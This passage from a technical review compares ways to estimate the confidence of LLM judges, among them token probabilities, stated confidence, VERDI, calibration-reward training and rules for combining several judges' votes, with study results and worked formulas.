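However, a correct "no" can have low alignment, while a "yes" that follows the rule always has high alignment. Suppose the summary of the council meeting makes three claims, and the judge finds two supported and the budget figure unsupported. The right verdict is "no", because one unsupported claim is enough, but only one of the three steps supports that verdict, so alignment is 0.33. (The paper gives 0.67 for a similar case, which does not match its own definition.) Alignment may therefore partly measure which verdict the judge gave.

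Qi and colleagues compared the signals on rubrics from a production system that checks text about jobs and applicants. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 476 items per rubric, the AUROCs were:

| What the rubric checks | Wrong verdicts, about | Token probability | Stated | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the text attributes any claims | 6 | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Whether those claims are accurate | 57 | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
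| Whether job details are accurate | 85 | 0.706 | – | 0.915 |
| Whether the skills mentioned are relevant | 51 | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Whether the text is logically plausible | 41 | 0.905 | – | 0.905 |
| Whether the text overpromises | 19 | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

VERDI did best on the three rubrics that call for checking details against a document. On overpromising, where the judge has no list of facts to check, VERDI was slightly worse than chance and stated confidence did best. The first row is based on about six wrong verdicts, so its ranking of the three signals could easily be luck. The second, third and fourth rows have enough errors for their rankings to be taken seriously.

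The explanation in terms of conflicting reasoning is less well supported than the results themselves. On the production data, the four simple word and quotation counts alone had an AUROC of 0.843, slightly above the 0.832 for all seven features, while the three structural quantities alone reached 0.715. Longer and more hesitant reasoning seems to have predicted errors better than the structural quantities did. On FEVER, however, a public set of claims checked against Wikipedia, adding the structural quantities raised AUROC from 0.690 to 0.750.

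On the public sets, VERDI's AUROC with GPT-4.1-mini was 0.72 for SummEval, 0.74 for FEVER and 0.91 for SciFact, which contains scientific claims. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.76, 0.66 and 0.80. Qi and colleagues also compared VERDI with a method that samples five lines of reasoning and measures their agreement. On matched items, VERDI scored much higher on FEVER (0.737 against 0.582) and about the same on SummEval (0.667 against 0.652), at a fifth of the cost.

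VERDI's main weakness is that it misses errors when the judge's reasoning is consistent. On FEVER, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8, often because the judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned correctly from its misreading. The fitted weights also transfer poorly between tasks. Weights fitted on the production data gave an AUROC of 0.52 on SummEval, so developers will probably need labels for each new task. VERDI also does not apply to pairwise comparison, which two of the other studies used.

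### For and against token probabilities

Token probability needs no output beyond the verdict and avoids the tendency of models to state round numbers. In the table of production rubrics, it had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on three of the four rubrics with both figures, including two with more than 50 errors. It also ranked the larger models' grades slightly better on two of the three sets of student answers. For DeepSeek-R1, it had the lowest ECE of the three signals that Tian and colleagues tried.

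Token probability fails badly in other experiments. When GPT-4.1-mini returned its verdicts as JSON, more than 99% of its token probabilities on the public sets were above 0.999. AUROC was 0.52 on FEVER, 0.51 on SciFact and 0.37 on SummEval. For the three Qwen3.5 judges, AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.49. On JudgeBench, MaxProb, one of the token-probability measures that Radharapu and colleagues tested, averaged 0.53 over seven judges, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence.

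The reasoning that comes before the verdict is one likely cause of this saturation. Once a judge has written that the source gives $4 million and the summary is therefore wrong, "no" is almost certain to be the next word, whether or not the judge read the article correctly. The token probability then measures how well the verdict follows from the reasoning. Saturation is not inevitable, however. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, but its low ECE and low TH-Score with this signal imply that few of its verdicts had a probability above 90%.

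Values above 0.999 can still leave some variation for a calibration map to use, although Qi and colleagues argue that they leave none. AUROC depends only on order, so the difference between 0.9991 and 0.9999 still counts. The SummEval AUROC of 0.37 is well below chance, which means that wrong verdicts tended to have the higher probability. A developer with labels could reverse the order and get an AUROC of 0.63 on that data, but the near-chance results on FEVER and SciFact give little reason to expect the same reversal on another task.

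The result also depends on where the developer reads the probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when reading its token probability.

| Signal and context | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
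| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |

Token probability looks worse than stated confidence in the first context but better in the second. Counting only clear changes, the signal with the higher AUROC changed between contexts in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The average token probability rose from 0.15 to 0.73, which turned apparent underconfidence into overconfidence. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt.

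These models were answering questions, with answers that could be several tokens long, so the effect on a one-word verdict may be smaller. A developer should still read the probability at the point where the judge produced its verdict, which is easy to do, rather than paste the verdict into a shorter prompt and score it afterwards.

According to Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 returns token probabilities only when the developer switches reasoning off, which could reduce accuracy. Stated confidence is available with reasoning on or off.

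### Why the rankings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the base-rate effect. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1's average confidence was about 90% when stated and 98% by vote share. If both averages stayed the same on easier pairs, votes would have the lower ECE once accuracy passed 94%, the midpoint between them. The signal with the lower ECE switched in this way for the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, from stated confidence on JudgeBench (67% accuracy) to votes on RewardBench (94% accuracy).

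Confidence estimates from repeated sampling depend on how much the answers vary. Radharapu and colleagues tried several temperatures, the setting that controls randomness. ECE was highest at zero, where a model nearly always repeats its answer, and for most judges it was lowest at 0.7. In their tests, judges also tended to become more overconfident with more than ten samples. Even with the best settings, votes had a lower ECE than stated confidence for four of the eight judges on JudgeBench, and a higher ECE for the other four.

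Model family also seems to matter, but the Llama and Qwen judges gave their verdicts in different formats. In the same experiments, confidence based on vote shares was too high for Llama judges and too low for Qwen judges. The Llama judges chose "A" or "B", while the Qwen judges scored each response from 0 to 10 and the higher score won. If Qwen 32B's majority verdicts were about as accurate as its single verdicts, its average vote share on JudgeBench was about 60%. Ten coin flips would give an average majority share of 62%, so some of the samples were probably ties or unreadable and counted for neither side. The scoring format, rather than the model family, may therefore explain the difference.

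The scale for stated confidence had less influence, at least in the grading study. Converting the 1-to-10 ratings differently changed the 8s and 9s by only one or two points, while stated confidence had a six-point advantage over votes.

Finally, the studies used different measures to choose the best signal. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues relied mainly on ECE, and Qi and colleagues on AUROC. Even two measures of ranking can favor different signals. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions and found that agreement among repeated answers had the strongest rank correlation with correctness, 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence. But keeping the answers in order of stated confidence gave a lower average error than keeping them in order of agreement, 0.30 against 0.44. With 50 questions, either difference could be due to chance.

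Across all four studies, no signal was best for every judge and task, and the methods with a clear advantage over stated confidence, the probe and VERDI, both learned from labelled verdicts. Stated confidence usually carried some information, but its AUROC varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.69 on JudgeBench and from 0.61 to 0.85 on the production rubrics. Without labels, stated confidence is a reasonable default because it comes with the verdict, and five or ten more calls did not reliably produce a better signal. With a few hundred labels, a developer can record stated confidence and, where the provider allows it, token probability in the same call, then measure which one better separates that judge's errors from its correct verdicts.

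## Whether better prompts and newer models make stated confidence usable

Most of the judges above were simply asked for a number. Hsiao argues that a better prompt makes stated confidence a practical signal on recent commercial models, and that the usual advice to prefer token probabilities is out of date. The evidence comes from up to 18 models on three datasets: AggreFact (2,700 claims to check against a source, 300 from each of nine tasks), SummEval (100 news articles with 17 summaries each), and HelpSteer2 (800 responses to users' prompts). The models judged each item in a single pass.

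### A warning and an argument for each side

The baseline is the prompt described earlier, which asks for a true-or-false answer and a confidence on a scale with defined ranges. Hsiao adds two instructions. One is a warning that begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations." It tells the judge to look for reasons it might be wrong before giving a high number, and adds that the judge is especially overconfident when it answers "False". The other, which Hsiao calls self-debate, makes the judge write the case for "True", the case for "False" and a conclusion before giving its verdict and confidence. For the council summary, the judge would have to list the details the article supports as well as the budget figure it contradicts.

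Ten models judged the AggreFact claims. The table gives adaptive ECE (the version with equal-mass bins) in percentage points for six of them and for each group of five. The last column gives the change in balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims) when the prompt contains both additions.

| Model | Baseline | Warning only | Warning and self-debate | Change in accuracy |
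|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 12.9 | 13.5 | −2.7 |
| Average of five older models | 11.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 | −1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 9.1 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 | −0.3 |
| Average of five newer models | 11.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 | +0.7 |

The warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. It lowered ECE for all ten models, while self-debate without the warning changed neither group's average ECE by more than 0.2 points. Self-debate had more effect on accuracy. Adding it to the warning lowered the older models' accuracy by 1.0 point and raised the newer models' by 0.6. A developer who uses GPT-5.4 would have to choose between accuracy and calibration, because self-debate raised its accuracy from 80.6% to 81.9% but also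 raised its ECE from 7.1 to 9.1 points.

Hsiao calls the two groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the dividing line is around mid-2025. The older group includes GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that June. The newer group includes GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

The newer models were also no better calibrated than the older ones. Their average ECE was almost the same with the baseline prompt and slightly higher with both additions. But they were better at following a longer prompt without losing accuracy. That result comes from only five models in each group, though the pattern held when Hsiao reran six of the models on almost entirely different claims from the same nine tasks.

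### Does the warning only lower the numbers?

Suppose a judge states 95% confidence for every verdict and is right 82% of the time. After a prompt warns it about overconfidence, it states 85% for every verdict. Its ECE falls from 0.13 to 0.03, but its AUROC is still 0.5, because a confidence that is the same for every verdict can't help anyone find the wrong ones. A developer with labels could have made the same correction by subtracting ten percentage points from the stated confidence.

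Neither ECE nor the Brier score can rule this out for Hsiao's judges. The two additions together lowered the Brier score in 67 of 90 combinations of model and task, 38 of them clearly. But the Brier score also improves, from 0.165 to 0.149, in the example above, where the judge only swaps one number for another.

Three other measures bear on the objection more directly, and all three use the probability that the claim is true, not the confidence in the verdict. (For ECE this choice makes the test stricter, because errors on "true" and "false" verdicts can't cancel out.)

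- Spread measures how evenly the probabilities fill the scale, with 100% for a perfectly even distribution. If the judge in the example answers "true" half the time, its probabilities occupy two of ten bins before and after the warning, and Spread stays at 45%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 67% to 81%, so that model did more than replace one favourite number with a lower one. Random numbers would also raise Spread, however.
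- Kendall's τ is a rank correlation between the probabilities and the experts' ratings. Lowering every confidence by the same amount normally leaves it unchanged. On SummEval, the two additions made τ depend less on how far the experts agreed about the quality being judged, so the order of the probabilities must have changed. But this dependence can weaken because τ rises where experts disagree or because it falls where they agree.
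- The Oracle–Prediction Gap is the accuracy a developer could gain by choosing the best cut-off for the probability instead of accepting the verdict. With both additions it fell close to zero for the newer models. A judge that always states 95% also has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't show that confidence is informative.

Hsiao does not report the AUROC of stated confidence for separating right verdicts from wrong ones, which would have answered the objection. Another good test would be to recalibrate the baseline prompt's stated confidence on some labelled claims and see whether the new prompt still does better on the rest.

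The warning also assumes that the judge is overconfident. Its sentence about "False" matches the error Hsiao found in the baseline on AggreFact, where the judges were especially overconfident at low probabilities. A judge that is already calibrated, perhaps because its items are easy, would become underconfident if it followed the warning. Without labels, a developer can't tell whether a judge is overconfident or already calibrated.

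### Reflection prompts

An earlier experiment did measure discrimination. Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, used Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B to rate conversations between people and chatbots. For each possible rating in turn, the judge writes an initial assessment, looks for mistakes in it, revises it, and states the probability that the rating is correct, all in one call. The rating with the highest probability is the verdict.

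They then adjust the confidence for how far the other likely ratings are from the chosen one. If E is the chosen rating and C_i is the probability stated for rating i, the formula is:

adjusted confidence = Σ [C_i / (1 + |i − E|)] / Σ C_i

Suppose the judge chooses 4 and gives it a probability of 0.7, with 0.2 on 5 and 0.1 on 3. The adjusted confidence is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.85. If the remaining 0.3 were all on a rating of 1, it would be 0.7 + 0.3/4, or about 0.78. On a private set of 314 conversations with about 15,000 ratings, the results were:

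| Prompt | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for every rating | 0.169 | 0.591 | 0.138 |
| With reflection | 0.301 | 0.697 | 0.256 |
| With reflection and the distance adjustment | 0.175 | 0.740 | 0.125 |

Reflection made the confidence much better at separating right from wrong ratings but much worse calibrated. When the stated probabilities add up to 1, the adjustment can only raise the confidence in the chosen rating, so its success suggests that reflection had made the judge underconfident. A prompt that asked for debate-style arguments raised AUROC almost as much, to 0.700, and had an even higher ECE of 0.322. Self-debate may therefore improve discrimination in Hsiao's judges too, even though it did not improve their ECE. However, the models in this experiment are old, and nobody outside the company can check the private data.

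### Token probabilities as an alternative

To compare stated confidence with token probabilities, Hsiao used G-Eval, an established method that asks the judge for a rating on a fixed scale and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. The comparison covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because GPT was the only leading family that still returned the necessary data across several releases. On SummEval, G-Eval's correlation with expert ratings depended less on how much the experts agreed than stated confidence's did for the two older models, but the reverse was true for the two newer ones. The average correlation for stated confidence also rose steadily from one model to the next, while G-Eval's fluctuated.

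This is modest evidence for a general reversal. It comes from four models by one company and three qualities of summaries, and G-Eval differs from the other prompts in both its rating scale and its source of confidence. A flatter relationship with expert agreement is not always better, since a score unrelated to the ratings would have a perfectly flat one. The steady rise in correlation is more convincing, but it measures how well scores match ratings, not how well they flag wrong verdicts.

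A stronger argument for stated confidence is that token probabilities are not always available. Claude and recent Gemini models return none. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, but o1 and GPT-5 return none, and the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, which may be too few to cover every spelling of "yes" and "no". A developer who builds a system around token probabilities may have to redesign it to use a newer model.

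Decision models, which have appeared since September 2026, are a partial replacement. They return a probability for each option instead of text. The first was JEV, made by TypeSafe. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested four decision models, from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Liquid AI and OpenAI, and cites an index that lists more than 170. TypeSafe has not published JEV's architecture, so its probabilities may not be token probabilities in the usual sense, but they serve the same purpose for a developer.

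### Judges released since mid-2026

The best evidence that newer models state more useful numbers comes from Li and colleagues, who did not use a warning. They asked each judge for a verdict and a probability for every allowed label, with no explanation, and took the highest probability as the confidence. HaluEval, the third set in the table, contains short answers to check against evidence. The figures are AUROCs from single calls:

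| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.628 | 0.538 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.698 | 0.599 | 0.778 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.803 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.831 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.774 |

In the earlier experiments on JudgeBench, the highest AUROC for stated confidence was 0.69. GPT-6 reached 0.907, and although it made only 24 errors, a 95% interval would still start at about 0.83. JudgeBench verdicts are also pairwise, a format Hsiao did not test.

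On both the JudgeBench and RewardBench pairs, GPT-6's stated confidence has a better Brier score than a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. The scores are 0.048 against 0.064 on JudgeBench and 0.058 against 0.069 on RewardBench. Li and colleagues add up the squared errors for both labels, so their scores are halved here to make them comparable with the others in this report.

The GPT-4.1 models answer immediately, while the later OpenAI models in the table reason first, even at the low setting that Li and colleagues chose, so a later release date is not the whole explanation. Reasoning did not guarantee a good result, though. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.631, and Qwen3.8 27B, a recent open model that also reasons, reached 0.607.

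On HaluEval, GPT-6 looks overconfident partly because some labels are wrong. In a subset of 240 answers, a team member reviewed every answer on which GPT-6 or JEV disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels. Replacing 28 labels reduced GPT-6's ECE from 0.123 to 0.010. The review covered few answers on which both judges matched the label, so it was unlikely to find wrong labels that made GPT-6 look better than it was. Still, a warning about overconfidence would probably have worsened GPT-6's calibration on this subset.

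Stated confidence failed when the judge had nothing to check the text against. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether 200 responses to general questions contained false claims, without giving it any reference. It agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96 and an AUROC of 0.51. They did not run GPT-6 on these responses.

Other recent results are mixed. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the decision models. On one type of hallucination, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. For every model and type of hallucination, confidence helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones, but only moderately.

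Experiments on question answering also show large differences between current models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. A smaller new model can be worse than its predecessors. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest, had the worst Brier score, 0.367. Guessing among the four options with 25% confidence would have scored better, at 0.188. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

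Stated confidence can still rank answers well when the numbers are near the top of the scale. On a set of medical questions in *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 76% of its wrong answers, compared with 14% for JEV. Yet switching to JEV would not have helped a developer who kept only the most confident half or so of the answers, because about 94% of those would be right with either model. GPT-6 Sol did well in this comparison partly because it made fewer errors overall.

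### Training with a calibration reward

A developer who can train the model has another option. Reasoning models usually learn by trial and error from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. With q for the confidence and y for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the reward is:

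reward = y − (q − y)²

The reward is 0.99 for a right answer stated with 90% confidence, −0.81 for a wrong answer at 90%, and −0.01 for a wrong answer at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

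The logarithmic score is strictly proper but lacks this second property. It adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero has a reward of 0, so training would favor the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues used a calibration reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Compared with ordinary training, the reward lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy hardly changed (from 63.0% to 62.1%). On six other question sets, ECE was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still high. A model trained with a calibration reward therefore still needs to be checked on the task it will be used for.

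They also found that, on this task, the training lowered ECE far more than the prompt, which asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. Adding this analysis to the ordinarily trained model reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model trained with the new reward raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

Wang, Luo and colleagues found that such training can lower ECE by matching average confidence to average accuracy, without improving discrimination. They also tried adding a supervised calibration step. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, this step lowered ECE from 19.8 to 10.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and from 23.3 to 10.7 on TriviaQA, but changed AUROC by less than 0.002 on either. On DROP, a reading test, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.74. All these models answered questions, so the reward still needs to be tested on judges. Any set of labelled verdicts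 could provide the outcomes.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

Some prompts let the judge decide for itself when to answer "cannot tell" or pass an item to a person. This works only if the judge's decisions follow its confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on question answering. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c), so answering pays only when:

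c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 91% with a penalty of 10, and 99% with a penalty of 100.

The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On HLE, a set of very difficult questions, their choice to answer or abstain followed the rule implied by their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. Explicitly telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

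Applying the threshold outside the model improved the scores of all ten models on HLE. GPT-5-nano's normalised score, for example, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But every score remained below zero, the score a model could have got by abstaining from every question. The models overstated their confidence so much on these questions that even the correct rule let through too many wrong answers.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a closer link between confidence and action. Gemma 27B abstained more often on questions where its measured confidence had been low in an earlier phase of the experiment, and it changed its behaviour when the prompt gave a confidence threshold. The results may differ because Gemma was given the threshold itself, while the other models had to work it out from a penalty. Until someone repeats these tests with judges, it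 is safer to have code compare the judge's stated confidence with a threshold chosen on labelled verdicts than to ask the judge when to escalate.

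## How several judgments become one confidence estimate

A developer who collects several judgments of the same item needs a rule for combining them into one verdict and one confidence estimate. The simplest rule is to take the majority verdict and treat its vote share as the probability that it is right. But vote share only measures agreement, and the majority can be right much more or less often than that, depending on how accurate the judges are and whether they make the same mistakes.

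### Five judges

Suppose five judges check whether sources support summaries. Half of the summaries are supported, each judge is right 70% of the time on both kinds, and the judges' errors are independent. The chance that exactly four judges are right is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and the chance that exactly four are wrong is 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.028. The majority in a 4–1 vote is therefore right with probability 0.360 / (0.360 + 0.028), or 0.93. The other splits work the same way:

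| Split | How often it occurs | Vote share | Majority is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 44% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4–1 | 39% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 5–0 | 17% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Vote share is too low for the two split votes and slightly too high for the unanimous one. Its ECE is about 0.096, and its AUROC is 0.74.

A short formula gives the same probabilities. If p is each judge's accuracy and m is the margin (votes for the majority minus votes against), the odds that the majority is right are:

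odds = (p / (1 − p))^m

Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so a 3–2 majority is exactly as likely to be right as a single judge. A 9–6 majority has the same vote share but a margin of three, so with judges who are each right 70% of the time, it would be right 93% of the time. Vote share therefore cannot be the probability that the majority is right, even for ideal judges, because it leaves out the number of judges and their accuracy. The two can be close by coincidence. With five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, majorities of 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 are right with probabilities 0.60, 0.77 and 0.88, and the ECE of vote share is only 0.02.

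Now suppose the five judges are each still right 70% of the time but always agree. Vote share is always 1.0, accuracy is 0.70, ECE is 0.30 and AUROC is 0.5. Real panels fall between these extremes, and the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were equivalent to about two independent ones.

### Opposite errors on different question sets

Real vote shares err in both directions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, combined four open models with five styles of prompt to make 20 agents that answer questions. A group's answer was the most common one, and its confidence was that answer's vote share. The agents answered independently or communicated in one of four patterns. The ECE and AUROC below are averages over all five arrangements:

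| Question set | Accuracy of one agent, answering alone | ECE of vote share | AUROC of vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81% | 0.180 | 0.83 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 71% | 0.114 | 0.82 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 59% | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro (expert multiple choice) | 41% | 0.117 | 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22% | 0.252 | 0.71 |

The accuracies follow from the rates at which communication turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right.

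Vote share was mostly too low on GSM8K and TriviaQA and too high on TruthfulQA. Huang and colleagues attribute the low values to the scatter of wrong answers. If eight of fifteen agents give the same number for a math problem and the other seven give seven different numbers, the vote share is only 53%, but the common answer is very probably right. This explanation doesn't apply to judges that choose between "yes" and "no", because they have only one way to be wrong, but the five-judge example shows that their vote share can be too low for another reason.

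The paper attributes the high values on TruthfulQA to communication, which can lead agents to agree on the same wrong answer. Low accuracy may be a simpler contributing cause. When a single agent is right only 22% of the time, even a modest vote share is likely to be too high as a confidence estimate.

Communication changed many individual answers. In the chain arrangement, agents answered one after another and saw all the earlier answers. On TruthfulQA, 32% of the agents that were right when answering alone became wrong in the chain, while 9% of those that were wrong alone became right. These changes nearly cancelled out in average accuracy, which rose by 0.6 percentage points because there were far more wrong answers to correct.

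Averaged over the five question sets, the ECE of vote share was 0.180 without communication, 0.195 in a chain and 0.146 in a debate. In the debate, every agent saw all the others' answers once and could revise its own. Results varied widely between question sets, so these averages don't establish that debate improves calibration in general.

### Averages and weighted votes

Vote share doesn't reflect how sure each judge is. Suppose five judges read the council summary that gives the budget as $14 million instead of $4 million. Three answer "no" with 60%, 60% and 55% confidence. The other two misread the article and answer "yes" with 95% and 90% confidence.

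To average the stated confidences, a developer first converts each one to a probability that the source supports the summary: 0.40, 0.40, 0.45, 0.95 and 0.90. The average is 0.62, so the combined verdict is "yes" with 62% confidence. Averaging the raw confidences would give 72%, which isn't the confidence in either verdict.

A weighted vote instead gives each judge a weight that depends on its confidence c, adds up the weights for each verdict, and picks the verdict with the larger total. In most versions, the winning verdict's share of the total weight can serve as the combined confidence. Tian and colleagues tested weights of c, the square root of c, and c divided by its entropy, H(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c). Entropy is highest at a confidence of 50% and falls to zero at 100%, so dividing by it favours judges with very high confidence.

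| Rule | Weight of a vote | Verdict | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 1 | no | 0.60 |
| Square-root weights | √c | no | 0.54 |
| Confidence weights | c | yes | 0.51 |
| Average probability | – | yes | 0.62 |
| Entropy weights | c / H(c) | yes | 0.75 |
| Log-odds weights | ln(c / (1 − c)) | yes | 0.98 |

The same five judgments can therefore yield a "no" at 60% or a "yes" at 98%.

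Log-odds weights come from Bayes' rule. If a judge is right 70% of the time, its "yes" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, and its "no" divides them by the same amount. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the total for independent judges is:

L = Σ over "yes" votes of ln(c / (1 − c)) − Σ over "no" votes of ln(c / (1 − c))

The probability that the claim is true is then 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). In the example, the "yes" votes add 2.94 and 2.20 and the "no" votes subtract 0.41, 0.41 and 0.20, so L is 4.13 and the probability is 0.98.

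A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote. When all the judges have the same accuracy, the formula reduces to the margin formula above.

These weights are only as accurate as the confidences used to compute them. A single judge at 99% has a weight of 4.60, more than the combined weight of five judges at 70% (4.24). At 100% the weight is infinite, so a developer has to cap confidence below that. For judges that often state 95% or more, it is safer to use each judge's measured accuracy in the formula instead of its stated confidence.

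The formula also assumes that true and false claims are equally common. If 80% of summaries are supported and each judge's confidence reflects that, adding five judges' log-odds counts the same base rate five times. Subtracting (n − 1) ln(π / (1 − π)) from L corrects this, where n is the number of judges and π is the fraction of claims that are true.

### Why an average of calibrated judges is underconfident

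Averaging introduces a systematic error of its own. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, so it stays too close to the middle.

The case of two forecasts, p₁ and p₂, shows why. Let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A calibrated forecast's covariance with Y equals its own variance, so the covariance of the average with Y is half of Var(p₁) plus half of Var(p₂). But the variance of the average itself is smaller:

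Var(average) = ½ Var(p₁) + ½ Var(p₂) − ¼ Var(p₁ − p₂)

If the forecasts ever differ, the last term is positive, so the covariance and the variance are unequal and the average cannot be calibrated. The outcomes also move more than the average does, which makes the average underconfident.

The five independent judges make this concrete. Each is right 70% of the time and always states 70%, so each is perfectly calibrated. After a 4–1 vote, the average is (4 × 0.7 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.62, although the majority is right 93% of the time. Even a unanimous vote only gives 0.70. The following table gives the ECE of three rules for these judges and for five that always agree:

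| Rule | Independent judges | Judges that always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.096 | 0.300 |
| Average probability | 0.239 | 0 |
| Log-odds weights | 0 | 0.286 |

Averaging is exactly right when the judges are copies of each other, because four copies give no more information than one. If the judges are independent, log-odds weights are exactly right instead. In both columns, each judge states 70% and is right 70% of the time, so examining the judges individually doesn't show which rule to use.

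*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) reports that an average forecast becomes more underconfident as the forecasters' opinions become more diverse. It proposes discarding the most extreme forecasts before averaging. In the 4–1 vote, dropping the highest and lowest probabilities raises the average from 0.62 to 0.70, which is still well below 0.93. If the judges are individually overconfident, averaging can improve calibration by pulling the estimate towards the middle. But if they also agree most of the time, the average stays nearly as overconfident as they are.

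### Estimating reliability without labels

A developer normally needs labelled examples to measure each judge's accuracy. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates it from the votes alone. For judges that answer "yes" or "no", it works as follows:

1. Take the share of "yes" votes on each item as a first guess at the probability that the claim is true.
2. Use these guesses in place of labels to estimate two rates for each judge: how often it answers "yes" when the claim is true, and how often when the claim is false.
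3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

With π for the estimated fraction of true claims and v_j for the vote of judge j, the third step is:

P(true | votes) = π · Π P(v_j | true) / [π · Π P(v_j | true) + (1 − π) · Π P(v_j | false)]

Here Π means "multiply over all judges". The result is a confidence for each item as well as a verdict.

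It may seem impossible to learn how accurate a judge is without knowing any right answers, but disagreement carries that information. Suppose three independent judges are equally accurate on true and false claims. If a₁₂ is how often judges 1 and 2 agree, then 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. The three pairs of judges give three such equations, and solving them for the first judge gives:

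(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

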